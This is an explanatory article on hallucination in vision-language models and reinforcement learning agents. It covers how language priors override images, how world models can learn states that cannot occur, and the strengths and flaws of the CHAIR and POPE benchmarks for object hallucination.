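# Hallucination in vision-language models and reinforcement learning agents

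## What hallucination means when there is an image or an environment to check against

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that sounds fluent or plausible but is not supported by the evidence it should reflect. A chatbot's invented citation is a familiar example. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, hallucinates when it reports something its image does not show. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent, which learns to choose actions in an environment to gain more reward over time, hallucinates when it predicts, values or pursues a situation that the environment cannot produce.

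In computer vision, "hallucination" long meant adding useful detail to a picture, for example generating a sharp face from a blurred one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the negative sense to machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one, and later authors extended it to false statements in general. A sentence can therefore be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is correct about the real world but counts as a hallucination when checked against the passage.

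### How a VLM gets from an image to text

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a common open design with three parts. A vision encoder, already trained on images, divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, a much smaller network, converts each list into the format the language model uses for tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model, trained beforehand on text alone, then receives the converted patches together with the user's question and processes them like ordinary tokens. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, with patches 14 pixels wide, becomes 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens.

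From there, the model generates text like any other language model. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Each new word therefore depends on the image tokens, the question and the words the model has already produced.

Other designs differ mainly in how the image enters the model. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compares eleven open models. Among them, Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder and takes in the image patches almost directly. Emu3 converts the image into tokens from the same vocabulary as its text. Llama-3.2 keeps the image out of the text sequence and gives the language model access to it through separate connections.

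### Why the language prior can outweigh the image

Nothing in this procedure forces the output to depend on the picture. The language model has learned from text which words tend to follow which, and that expectation, the language prior, exists whatever the image shows. The dependence of an output on the actual image or observation is its grounding. One simple check on grounding is to withhold the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs each test with a "blind" control, in which the same model answers the same prompt without a picture, and the difference in accuracy measures what the image contributed. (A confident description of an image that nobody supplied goes by a separate name, mirage.)

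Vankadaru and DuTell studied what happens when a model's prior and the image disagree, using WHOOPS, a collection of deliberately odd pictures. In one picture, an eagle sits on a pirate's shoulder, where text alone would suggest a parrot. They counted an item as a conflict for a model only if the model preferred the expected answer without the image, which left about 400 items per model. When given the image, the models preferred the answer it supported in 64 to 82% of conflicts, depending on the model, and the expected answer in the rest. These pictures are meant to provoke the error, so the figures don't estimate how often it occurs on ordinary photographs.

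Two quantities shifted the outcome. The fitted relation was

log-odds(image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c

where τ is the clarity of the image, which falls as the researchers add blur or noise, and π is the strength of the prior, measured by putting the question without the image. Both weights, a and b, were reliably above zero on ten of the eleven models. Because the terms add, blurring costs the image about the same in log-odds whether the prior is weak or strong. The clarity effect also appeared in three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. However, the two terms together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items in the open models. They describe a tendency and are of little use for predicting a single answer.

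The prior can also change the answer when the image stays the same. In an example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a caption describes a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her face or nose. Rewording the caption without changing its meaning lowered the prior probability of "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". This is one of ten selected cases, so it shows that the effect exists but is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

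Some evidence suggests that the model did detect the eagle, even though it answered wrongly. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that drawing eight answers instead of one raised the share of items with at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points, and concludes that the visual evidence was available but suppressed. This is weak evidence on its own, because extra attempts also help a model that is guessing. More persuasively, Vankadaru and DuTell amplified 20 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, chosen because they pushed most strongly towards the image's answer. This reversed 12 to 33% of the cases in which the model had followed its prior, and on eight of the nine models tested it did better than amplifying random heads. In the reversed cases, at least, usable information from the image had reached the network, but it remains unclear whether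 it had in the majority that did not change.

### How an RL agent learns

An RL agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, and the value of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from it, with later rewards discounted.

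Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a column of five squares. The agent starts in one of the three middle squares and can move up or down. Entering the top or bottom square ends the episode, and the only reward is 1, for entering the bottom square, which is the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. For an agent that always moves down, the square just above the goal has a value of 1, the next one up 0.9, and the highest of the three 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a discount factor of 0, only the square next to the goal would have any value.

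The agent does not know these numbers at the start. One standard method, temporal difference learning, corrects its estimates after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, r the reward, γ the discount factor and η the size of the correction. Suppose all estimates begin at 0 and η is 0.5. The first step into the goal raises the estimate for the square above it to 0.5. When the agent later steps into that square from the one above, the estimate for the upper square rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the goal because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next square, and errors can spread the same way.

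### Real experience and predicted experience

In the example so far, every step really happened. Practising on real steps is reliable but slow, and it is expensive when each step moves a robot. The agent can instead learn a world model, which predicts the result of an action, and practise on the model's predictions. Applying the model step after step produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states.

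Dyna, a design from 1990, learns from both real and simulated steps. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* compares it with Q-learning, a method without a world model, in a grid of 3,277 states. Q-learning needed 531,000 real steps to reach the best policy, while Dyna needed 62,000. Dyna required more computation, though, with about 3 million updates against Q-learning's 531,000.

Those figures do not include a second drawback. If a world model wrongly predicted that moving up from the highest middle square in the column leads to the goal, practice on this prediction would push the value of that square towards 1 instead of 0.81, and the agent would learn to move up and end the episode without a reward. Real experience in that square would have corrected the error at once. A hallucinated state is, roughly, one that a model produces although it does not exist in the environment or cannot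 be reached from where the agent is. Researchers formalise this in more than one way.

Some RL papers use "hallucinated" in a different sense. In H-UCRL, an exploration method introduced in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020), the agent plans as if it could bring about the most favourable outcome that its uncertainty still allows. This optimism steers it towards parts of the environment where its uncertainty is high. Because the optimism is deliberate, it isn't a malfunction even if the imagined outcome turns out to be false.

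Developers also apply RL to VLMs, which adds to the confusion. In RL post-training, a trained model answers a set of questions, a scoring rule grades the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines systems of this kind. Such a model need not act in any environment. Its "action" is a piece of text that leaves the image unchanged, and its hallucinations are still unsupported statements about an image. The categories overlap once a VLM controls a robot or a web browser, because its output then changes what it observes next.

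### What does not count

Liu and colleagues propose that any judgment that a model has hallucinated should specify three things: a reference world that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can observe, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. *OmniHallu* (2026) also counts any claim that the input does not support. If a caption calls the man in a photograph a teacher and nothing in the picture settles his job, the caption is a hallucination under this wider definition, but under the first the claim is only unknown. The wider definition is more useful for images, since a person who relies on the caption cannot tell a guess from an observation.

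Several neighbouring errors need separating from hallucination, and the first is the hardest.

Misrecognition means misreading something in the image, such as taking a distant wolf for a dog, whereas hallucination in the strict sense means adding something absent, such as a dog in an empty yard. The two errors arise differently but can produce the same word. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) partly distinguishes them by counting wrong answers that match the prior separately from ambiguous and other responses. Other work uses "hallucination" more loosely. *HalluClear* (2026), which classifies the errors of agents that operate software from screenshots, separates inventing a button from misunderstanding what a real button does, but calls both hallucinations. Published hallucination rates often combine the two kinds of error.

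**Omission.** A caption that leaves out the dog asserts nothing false about it. It may be a poor caption all the same.

If a model correctly names a tower in a photograph but gives the wrong year for its construction, it has made a factual error about the world that the photograph cannot reveal. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) counts conflicts with established world knowledge as hallucinations. A narrower definition includes only conflicts with what the image shows, which has the advantage that each claim needs to be checked against only one source.

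Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to press "Submit" on a payment form that offers only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent hallucinates if it tries to click a Submit button, but makes a planning error if it reads the page correctly and presses Cancel.

### A record outside the model

Open-ended text often lacks a complete reference. Liu and colleagues concede that evaluators have to construct one to check a general answer, such as a dated snapshot of Wikipedia. Evaluators then measure how well the answer agrees with it. An image or an environment makes answers easier to check. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies objects in captions because that setting offers the clearest correct labels. Someone still has to list what a photograph contains, and the list can have gaps. A simulator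 provides a more complete reference because it stores its own state.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on grid worlds, chess positions and computer terminals. The models read text descriptions rather than pictures, but in the grid worlds a program can still check each answer against the stored state without a human judge. The stored state also makes it possible to sort errors by type. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 erred on 0.4% of questions about what it could directly observe and on 25.3% of questions about what an action would cause. The definition counts both a miscalculated consequence and an invented object as hallucinations, though the two may not deserve the same name.

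### Precision, recall and F1

Three standard measures summarise how well a model's positive answers match the record. Suppose a model answers 100 questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and the object is present in 50 of the images. The model answers "yes" 60 times, and 45 of those answers are right.

- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct: 45/60 = 0.75. The 15 wrong ones affirm absent objects, which is object hallucination.
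- Recall is the share of present objects that the model affirms: 45/50 = 0.90. The five it misses are omissions.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82. It is high only if both are high.

A program can invent many objects and still have a fairly high F1. If it answers "yes" to all 100 questions without looking at any image, and the correct answer to half of them is "no", its precision is 0.50, its recall is 1 and its F1 is about 0.67. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reports F1 for POPE, a widely used test built from yes-or-no questions about objects. That score alone doesn't show how many of the errors were invented objects and how many were missed ones.

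## Image captions that name absent objects: the CHAIR study

Research on object hallucination goes back largely to a 2018 study of captioning models. These predecessors of today's VLMs described a photograph in one short sentence, and developers scored them by comparing that sentence with captions people had written for the same photograph. CIDEr, one of the most common scores, measures the overlap in wording and gives distinctive words more weight. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that a model could do well on such scores while naming objects that were not in the picture. They proposed a measure that counts those objects directly, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance).

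### How CHAIR works

The study used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Annotators had outlined the objects in each image that belong to 80 categories, among them person, dog, dining table and cell phone. Each image also came with several human captions. CHAIR uses both in four steps:

1. A program splits the generated caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 categories, so that "player" counts as a person. Special rules cover two-word names, so that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
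3. It lists the categories that the image contains, taking them from the annotators' outlines and from the human captions, which go through the same synonym list.
4. If a category appears in the generated caption but not on the image's list, the program counts it as hallucinated.

The third step needs both sources. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables. People call both a "table", so the human captions supply the missing ones. Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and the outlines fill those gaps. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, the measured hallucination rate rose because the program flagged objects that were in the photograph.

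CHAIR reports two numbers:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

The first is 1 minus precision. The second treats a caption with one invented object the same as a caption with five.

In the study's example, a model called Neural Baby Talk (NBT) described a photograph with no bench in it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". One of the three categories the caption mentions (person, cell phone and bench) is absent, so its CHAIRi is 1/3, and its CHAIRs is 1 because it contains an invented object. A second model, TopDown, wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, which gives 0 on both measures. CIDEr scored the caption with the bench higher, at 0.87 compared with 0.54 for the correct one.

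Human ratings modestly support the new measure. Raters scored captions from five models on 500 images. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with their ratings, and CIDEr combined with CHAIRs had a correlation of 0.32.

### What the 2018 models invented

On the standard COCO test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named at least one absent object, depending on the model. NBT, which builds its sentences around the output of an object detector, had the lowest rate. LRCN, an older design that works from a single summary of the whole image, had the highest.

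Furniture made up 20 to 50% of the hallucinated objects, depending on the model. The dining table was the most common one for nearly every model, and it often followed the words "sitting" or "on top of". Models also added a laptop to pictures of cats and a surfboard to pictures of beaches. The hallucinated object came on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, after the earlier words had already suggested a scene.

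Rohrbach and colleagues then tested the models on a split of COCO in which no pair of objects from the test captions occurs in the training captions. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and the rate for FC, a simpler model, rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. These increases are consistent with the models having partly memorised which objects appear together. NBT's rate fell to 6.2%, but its detector had already seen the test images during training, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

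### Whether the errors came from the image or from the language

When a caption mentions a fork that isn't in the image, the model may have misread the image, or "fork" may be a likely word after "a plate of food with broccoli and a". To distinguish these explanations, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two additional models. One estimated the probability of each object category from the image alone, and the other ranked possible next words using only the preceding words.

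Image consistency is the probability that the image-only model assigns to the word. Language consistency is 1/R, where R is the word's rank in the language model's list, so the top candidate scores 1 and the fifth scores 0.2. For the broccoli picture, the language model ranked "fork" first. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, so "fork" was more consistent with the language than with the image.

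The researchers also tested TopDown with parts removed. The retrained full version hallucinated in 10.8% of captions. Removing its attention mechanism, which weights different regions of the image, raised this to 14.2%, and also removing the feature map that records where things are raised it to 25.7%. As hallucination increased across the variants, their errors became less like the image model's and more like the language model's. FC's errors shifted in the opposite direction during training, resembling the language model's early on and the image model's later.

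Removing the spatial information was an intervention, so the increase in hallucination that followed is good evidence that poorer visual input makes models hallucinate more. The consistency scores are weaker evidence about the cause of any single error, because an image classifier trained on COCO can also learn that laptops tend to appear with cats. In that case, an error that looks visual would still come from a learned association.

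An invented object also affects the rest of the sentence. The researchers blocked TopDown from producing the names of absent objects and compared the results with its ordinary captions. Where an ordinary caption had named an absent object, the words that followed differed 47.3% of the time. In some captions, one invented object led to another, such as a "dog" followed by a "frisbee".

### Training on the caption score

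By 2018 developers often trained captioning models in two stages. The model first learned to predict the words of human captions. It then went through self-critical training, a form of RL post-training that used the CIDEr score as the reward. The bench example suggests that this second stage could encourage hallucination, since the caption with the invented bench would have earned the larger reward.

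| Model | CIDEr, before → after RL | Captions with an absent object, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models that Rohrbach and colleagues trained this way. Hallucination rose for the three with attention, stayed level for LRCN and fell slightly for FC. The test set has about 5,000 images, so TopDown named an absent object in about 260 more captions, and FC in about 50 fewer. The researchers suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. A caption that matches enough of the expected words can score well despite one false object.

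The effect persisted in larger models. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared published versions of several models with and without the CIDEr stage. With that stage, the share of VinVL Base captions that named an absent object rose from 10.0% to 10.9% on COCO, and from 21.2% to 32.1% on NoCaps, a collection with many objects that COCO lacks. For OFA Large, the share fell from 8.9% to 8.1% on COCO but rose from 10.2% to 12.4% on NoCaps. In one example, OFA without the CIDEr stage described a dresser with drawers, and the version with it added a mirror that was not there. Dai and colleagues think the reward encourages more detailed guesses, which are more often wrong when the objects are unfamiliar.

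These results concern one reward, and later RL post-training of VLMs uses others, which have their own effects. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested a model trained adversarially, against a second network trained to distinguish its captions from human ones. Its hallucination rate was 8.2%, against 10.7% for its ordinary counterpart, even though its CIDEr score was much lower (79.3 against 100.4).

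### Words outside the list and objects without labels

CHAIR can only detect invented objects that belong to its 80 categories. If a caption mentions a nun and a loaf of bread that aren't in the photograph, CHAIR counts no error because neither is on the list. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to extract the objects from a caption, then measures how close each is in meaning to the objects in the human captions and in a detector's output.

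Both measures were tested on captions in which one object had been replaced with a wrong one. On COCO images, CHAIR identified the wrong object in 79% of cases and ALOHa in 40%. On NoCaps, which includes objects outside the vocabulary that CHAIR's word matching was made for, CHAIR identified 14% and ALOHa 45%.

CHAIR can also miscount objects that are in its vocabulary. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) examined long captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model. Of the 440 hallucinations that the official CHAIR program counted, 127 were miscounts. The program had counted the colour orange as the fruit, "seated" as a seat and therefore a chair, and the dog in "no dog" as a dog in the picture. Removing the miscounts lowered the share of captions with an absent object from 57.8% to 46.0%. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B had only 9 miscounts among 431, so the problem affects some models more than others.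 Chen and colleagues point out that CHAIR also misses some errors. If a caption describes two people in a picture of one, CHAIR does not count a hallucination, because the category is present.

COCO's object labels can also be incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotators missed 13.1% of the 4,666 objects in a sample of 600 COCO images. The effect on CHAIR is smaller than this figure suggests because CHAIR only checks whether a category is present, so one labelled book is enough for a shelf of twenty. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that COCO's labels are about 99% complete at the category level. The human captions supply some of the missing categories.

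### Free-form text

A VLM asked to describe an image in detail writes a paragraph instead of a nine-word sentence, and the extra length alone raises CHAIRs. If each object a model names had an independent 5% chance of being absent, about 14% of captions with three objects would contain an error, compared with 64% of captions with twenty. Qwen3-VL-8B's CHAIRs of 57.8% is therefore not evidence that it is worse than the models of 2018, and its rate per object was 9.5%. Scores also change with the wording of the prompt, which is one reason other researchers turned to yes-or-no questions.

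Longer descriptions contain more remarks about things outside the picture. A model describing a fruit shop might write that the display is inviting for shoppers, and CHAIR would count "shoppers" as a hallucinated person if nobody is pictured. Kaul and colleagues designed THRONE for these longer descriptions. A VLM describes each of 5,000 COCO images in detail. Three language models from the open FLAN-T5 family then read each description, without the image, and answer three versions of a question about whether an object is present, for each of the 80 COCO categories. THRONE keeps a verdict only if all nine answers agree, and compares it with COCO's labels to compute precision and recall. Its main score, F0.5, is like F1 but gives precision more weight.

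Kaul and colleagues checked 165 descriptions by hand and estimated that CHAIR misjudged 8.8% of objects and THRONE 4.3%. Even the best of the eleven VLMs tested invented about a fifth of the objects they named, averaged over categories. Of 71 false objects in the hand check, 69 were hallucinated outright and only 2 were misrecognitions, in which the model confused similar things such as a squash racket and a tennis racket.

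### Mentioning an object and claiming that it is there

THRONE's judges still have to decide what a description asserts, and Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, found that they often decide wrongly. The paper distinguishes four ways in which a caption can name an object without asserting its presence:

- It describes a depiction, as in "a painting of a ship".
- It gives a purpose, as in "a bench for people to sit on".
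- It denies the object, as in "no cars are visible".
- It hedges, as in "possibly a remote control".

Hsu and colleagues collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five VLMs. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each mention was a claim, based on the text alone, and COCO's labels to determine whether the object was present. Two people who relabelled 250 mentions agreed with GPT-4o's classification about 91% of the time.

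CHAIR counted 46 to 54% of the non-claims as hallucinations, depending on the model. THRONE counted 48 to 55% when it used a majority vote instead of its usual unanimous one. This version wrongly counted at most 14% of denials, compared with 30 to 68% for CHAIR, but did worse than CHAIR on depictions. The unanimous rule mostly avoids the problem by leaving such mentions unscored. A stronger judge, Llama-3.1-8B, still counted 41% of the non-claims from the four newer VLMs as hallucinations.

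Counting non-claims as hallucinations distorts CHAIR more when a model makes few false claims. In 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 don't claim that the object is present, and CHAIR counts some 25 of these as hallucinations. About 63 of the other 950 are false claims, of which CHAIR catches 43. Non-claims therefore make up 25 of the 68 hallucinations it counts, or 37%. The share is 28 to 37% for the four newer models but about 2% for LLaVA-1.5, which rarely hedges and makes false claims far more often (28.2% of its claims, against 5.7 to 8.9% for the newer models). CHAIR was adequate for LLaVA-1.5 but is misleading for the newer models, and a developer could improve a model's score simply by training it to hedge less.

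How to classify the hedges is open to dispute. A caption that says there is "possibly a bird" on the roof still gives information, and a blind user might reasonably call it an error if the roof is bare. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is a matter of convention. Depictions and purposes do not depend on that convention, and CHAIR also counts between a third and a half of them as hallucinations.

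### The reward for saying little

CHAIR does not penalize captions for leaving objects out. As Kaul and colleagues observe, a model that named one object correctly and wrote "A natural scene" for every other image would get a perfect score. Real systems can also score better while leaving out more objects. *FADE* (2026) compares methods for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. VISTA achieved the lowest CHAIRs, reducing it from 49.8% to 19.2%, but recall also fell from 80.6% to 62.6%.

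Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of an improvement in CHAIR scores comes from naming fewer objects. The study tested four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained to prefer accurate answers over hallucinated ones. All four had a lower CHAIRi (3.4 to 12.1%) than the original model (14.4%). They also named fewer of the objects that were present, with recall falling from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. F1, computed over distinct objects, did not improve significantly for any of them.

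Lee then made the original model stop earlier. A language model ends its text by choosing a special end token, so adding a constant to that token's score at every step makes it stop sooner. Lee raised the constant until the original model's recall matched that of each trained version. Matching the recall of the version called RLAIF-V lowered the original's CHAIRi from 14.4% to about 7.6%, compared with RLAIF-V's 3.4%. Stopping early therefore reproduced 61% of the improvement without any training. Across the three versions with a large improvement and two sets of images, the share ranged from 58 to 86%. Early stopping works because invented objects cluster late in a caption, as they already did in 2018. Naming fewer objects does not explain the remaining 4 points or so of RLAIF-V's improvement.

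Caption length is a poor guide to how many objects a caption names. RLAIF-V wrote slightly longer captions than the original model, 93 words against 90, but named 2.2 categories per caption instead of 3.2. When Lee matched the original to the trained versions by length instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 22% of the improvement for those three. A shared length limit does not hold coverage equal, which weakens a common defence of other methods. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), for example, reports an intervention that cut captions from 61 to 30 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70, and argues from tests under such a limit that the improvement was more than truncation.

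Lee also lowered the end token's score to let the three trained versions write more, but they recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost recall because 94 to 96% of the added object mentions repeated categories the caption had already named. The original model's caption of the same image still contained about half of the categories that the trained versions missed.

Some hallucination can be removed with little loss of recall. Wang and Lai built a filter that rejects the riskiest object mentions as LLaVA-1.5-7B generates text. Rejecting a fifth of mentions cut CHAIRs from 50.0% to 29.2% and recall only from 80.1% to 77.8%. Rejecting half cut CHAIRs to 3.6%, but recall dropped to 53.7%. Which setting is better depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed on whether they wanted captions to be complete or correct. F1 weights the two equally,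 so it doesn't show which setting suits a reader who prefers one over the other.

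## Yes-or-no questions about absent objects: the POPE test

A model's CHAIR score depends on what it writes about, which a small change in the prompt can alter. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five early VLMs to caption 2,000 COCO photographs, once with a prompt for "a short caption" and once with a prompt for "a brief description". Although the two prompts mean nearly the same thing, the second raised the share of LLaVA's captions that named an absent object from 32.7% to 62.7%, and mPLUG-Owl's from 25.4% to 76.8%.

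Caption length explains much of the change. mPLUG-Owl's captions nearly tripled in length under the second prompt, while InstructBLIP's stayed at about eight words and its rate stayed between 3 and 4%. The longer captions also had a higher share of invented objects, which rose for LLaVA from 10.5% of the objects named under the first prompt to 18.8% under the second.

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the caption with direct questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" They called the test POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). To score an answer, a program only has to recognise a yes or a no, and a model cannot improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

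### How the questions are built

POPE uses 500 COCO images and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The test has three settings of 3,000 questions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

- The random setting draws them from all the COCO categories that the image lacks.
- The popular setting takes the most frequent objects in the whole collection that the image lacks.
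- The adversarial setting takes the absent objects that most often accompany the ones present, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen without one.

The last two settings are based on the objects that the models had hallucinated in their captions. For four of the five models, the ten most frequent COCO objects accounted for 42 to 55% of the hallucinated objects. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often appear with a table accounted for 56 to 66%.

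All three settings use the same images and the same questions about present objects, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE*. A model that scores lower in the adversarial setting than in the random one has therefore almost always said yes to more absent objects.

The format is easy to extend. *Mask What Matters* (2026) describes a 27,000-question version that adds two other image collections, and researchers have adapted the test to three-dimensional scenes. To test models on images without labels, Li and colleagues used a segmentation program to list the objects. When they tried this on COCO, MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 fell from 71.4% to 62.7%, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

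### Why the share of "yes" answers matters

A model that answers "yes" to every POPE question has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is about 67% because its recall is 100%. Two other strategies have the same accuracy but a lower F1, which is 50% for flipping a coin and 0 for always answering "no".

This ordering is odd for a test of hallucination, because the model with the highest F1 of the three answered "yes" for every absent object, while the one with the lowest never did. POPE results therefore include the share of "yes" answers, which should be near 50%. A much higher share indicates a bias toward answering "yes".

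The bias also weakens one argument for the test. Li and colleagues put the POPE question to LLaVA in four different wordings, and its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. Its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption prompts, so they concluded that POPE is more stable. But LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time under the standard wording, and the F1 of a model that almost always answers "yes" stays near 67% however the question is phrased. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how stable the score would be for a model that distinguishes present from absent objects.

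An apparent yes-bias can also come from the scoring program. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut that ignores the model's written answer and compares the scores of two tokens, "yes" and "no". LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Across 9,000 questions, the model never produced either version that the shortcut compares.

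In the adversarial setting, the shortcut wrongly counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". This raised the share of "yes" answers from 45% to 76% and lowered F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%, although the model's answers had not changed. Published adversarial baselines for this model range from 73.5% to 82.1%. Five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed report adversarial improvements smaller than the 6.1-point drop from this error. None of the six describes its method for classifying answers as "yes" or "no", so it is unknown whether the error affected any of them.

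### Scores in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, three of the five models tested, LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to nearly every question and scored close to 50%. InstructBLIP did best, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points from the random to the adversarial setting.

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) ran nine newer open models on 200 questions from each setting. The table compares some of them with the 2023 models.

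| Model | Tested by | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: popular | Accuracy: adversarial | "Yes" answers: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | Li and colleagues | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| LLaVA | Li and colleagues | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Li and colleagues | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Li and colleagues | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% | 69.0% |
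| Pixtral-12B | Hong and Quan | 85.0% | 81.0% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hong and Quan | 87.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 38.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Hong and Quan | 92.0% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Hong and Quan | 92.0% | 88.5% | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Hong and Quan | 91.5% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 51.5% |

POPE no longer separates strong models. Seven of the nine models scored between 85 and 88.5% overall, and with 600 questions per model, sampling error alone is about ±2.6 points. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a 2024 model, scored slightly higher than the much larger and newer Qwen3-VL-32B.

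Results on the full test look similar. *SpecLook* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B scored 92.1%, 89.1% and 87.6% in the three settings, an average of 89.6%. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) reports 88.8% for the 8B version and 89.1% for the 32B version. These results come from different set-ups, but they show no sign that the 32B version does better than the 2B version, despite being sixteen times as large. The 8B and 32B versions both scored only 58.1% on *PVFH-Bench*'s own questions, which rest on a false premise about the picture.

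The test is still useful for showing which way a model errs, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. Hong and Quan's adversarial figures imply that Pixtral said yes to 47 of 100 absent objects and missed 8 of 100 present ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B said yes to only 2 absent objects but missed 26 present ones.

POPE can also reveal a technique's side effects. The model DeepEyes-7B can zoom in on parts of an image. In *SpecLook*'s tests, zooming raised its accuracy on a benchmark of small objects from 78.0% to 89.0% but lowered its adversarial POPE accuracy from 87.3% to 81.8%. *SpecLook* notes elsewhere that zoomed views tend to make models report absent objects, which may explain the drop.

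### Wrong labels in COCO

Some of the remaining errors are in the answer key. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 POPE images and agree on each label. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. In the wrong ones, the annotators had overlooked things such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. A typical ambiguous case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

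These errors limit how high an accurate model can score. The questions are split evenly between the two kinds, so about 5.5% have the wrong official answer, and a model that answered every clear question truthfully could score at most 94.5%. Roughly another 9% are ambiguous. If the model disagreed with COCO's labels on half of those, it would score about 90%, close to the best models' current scores. The plateau may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the models' own mistakes.

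Neuhaus and Hein published the corrected labels as RePOPE, which leaves out the ambiguous questions, and rescored 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model answers "yes" more often, so it had gained more from labels that wrongly listed an object as present. The 78B model had lost points for correctly answering "no" about such objects.

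In POPE, labels for absent objects are a more common error than missed objects, which were the earlier concern about COCO. Since CHAIR relies on the same labels, it would accept a caption that calls the scooter a motorcycle.

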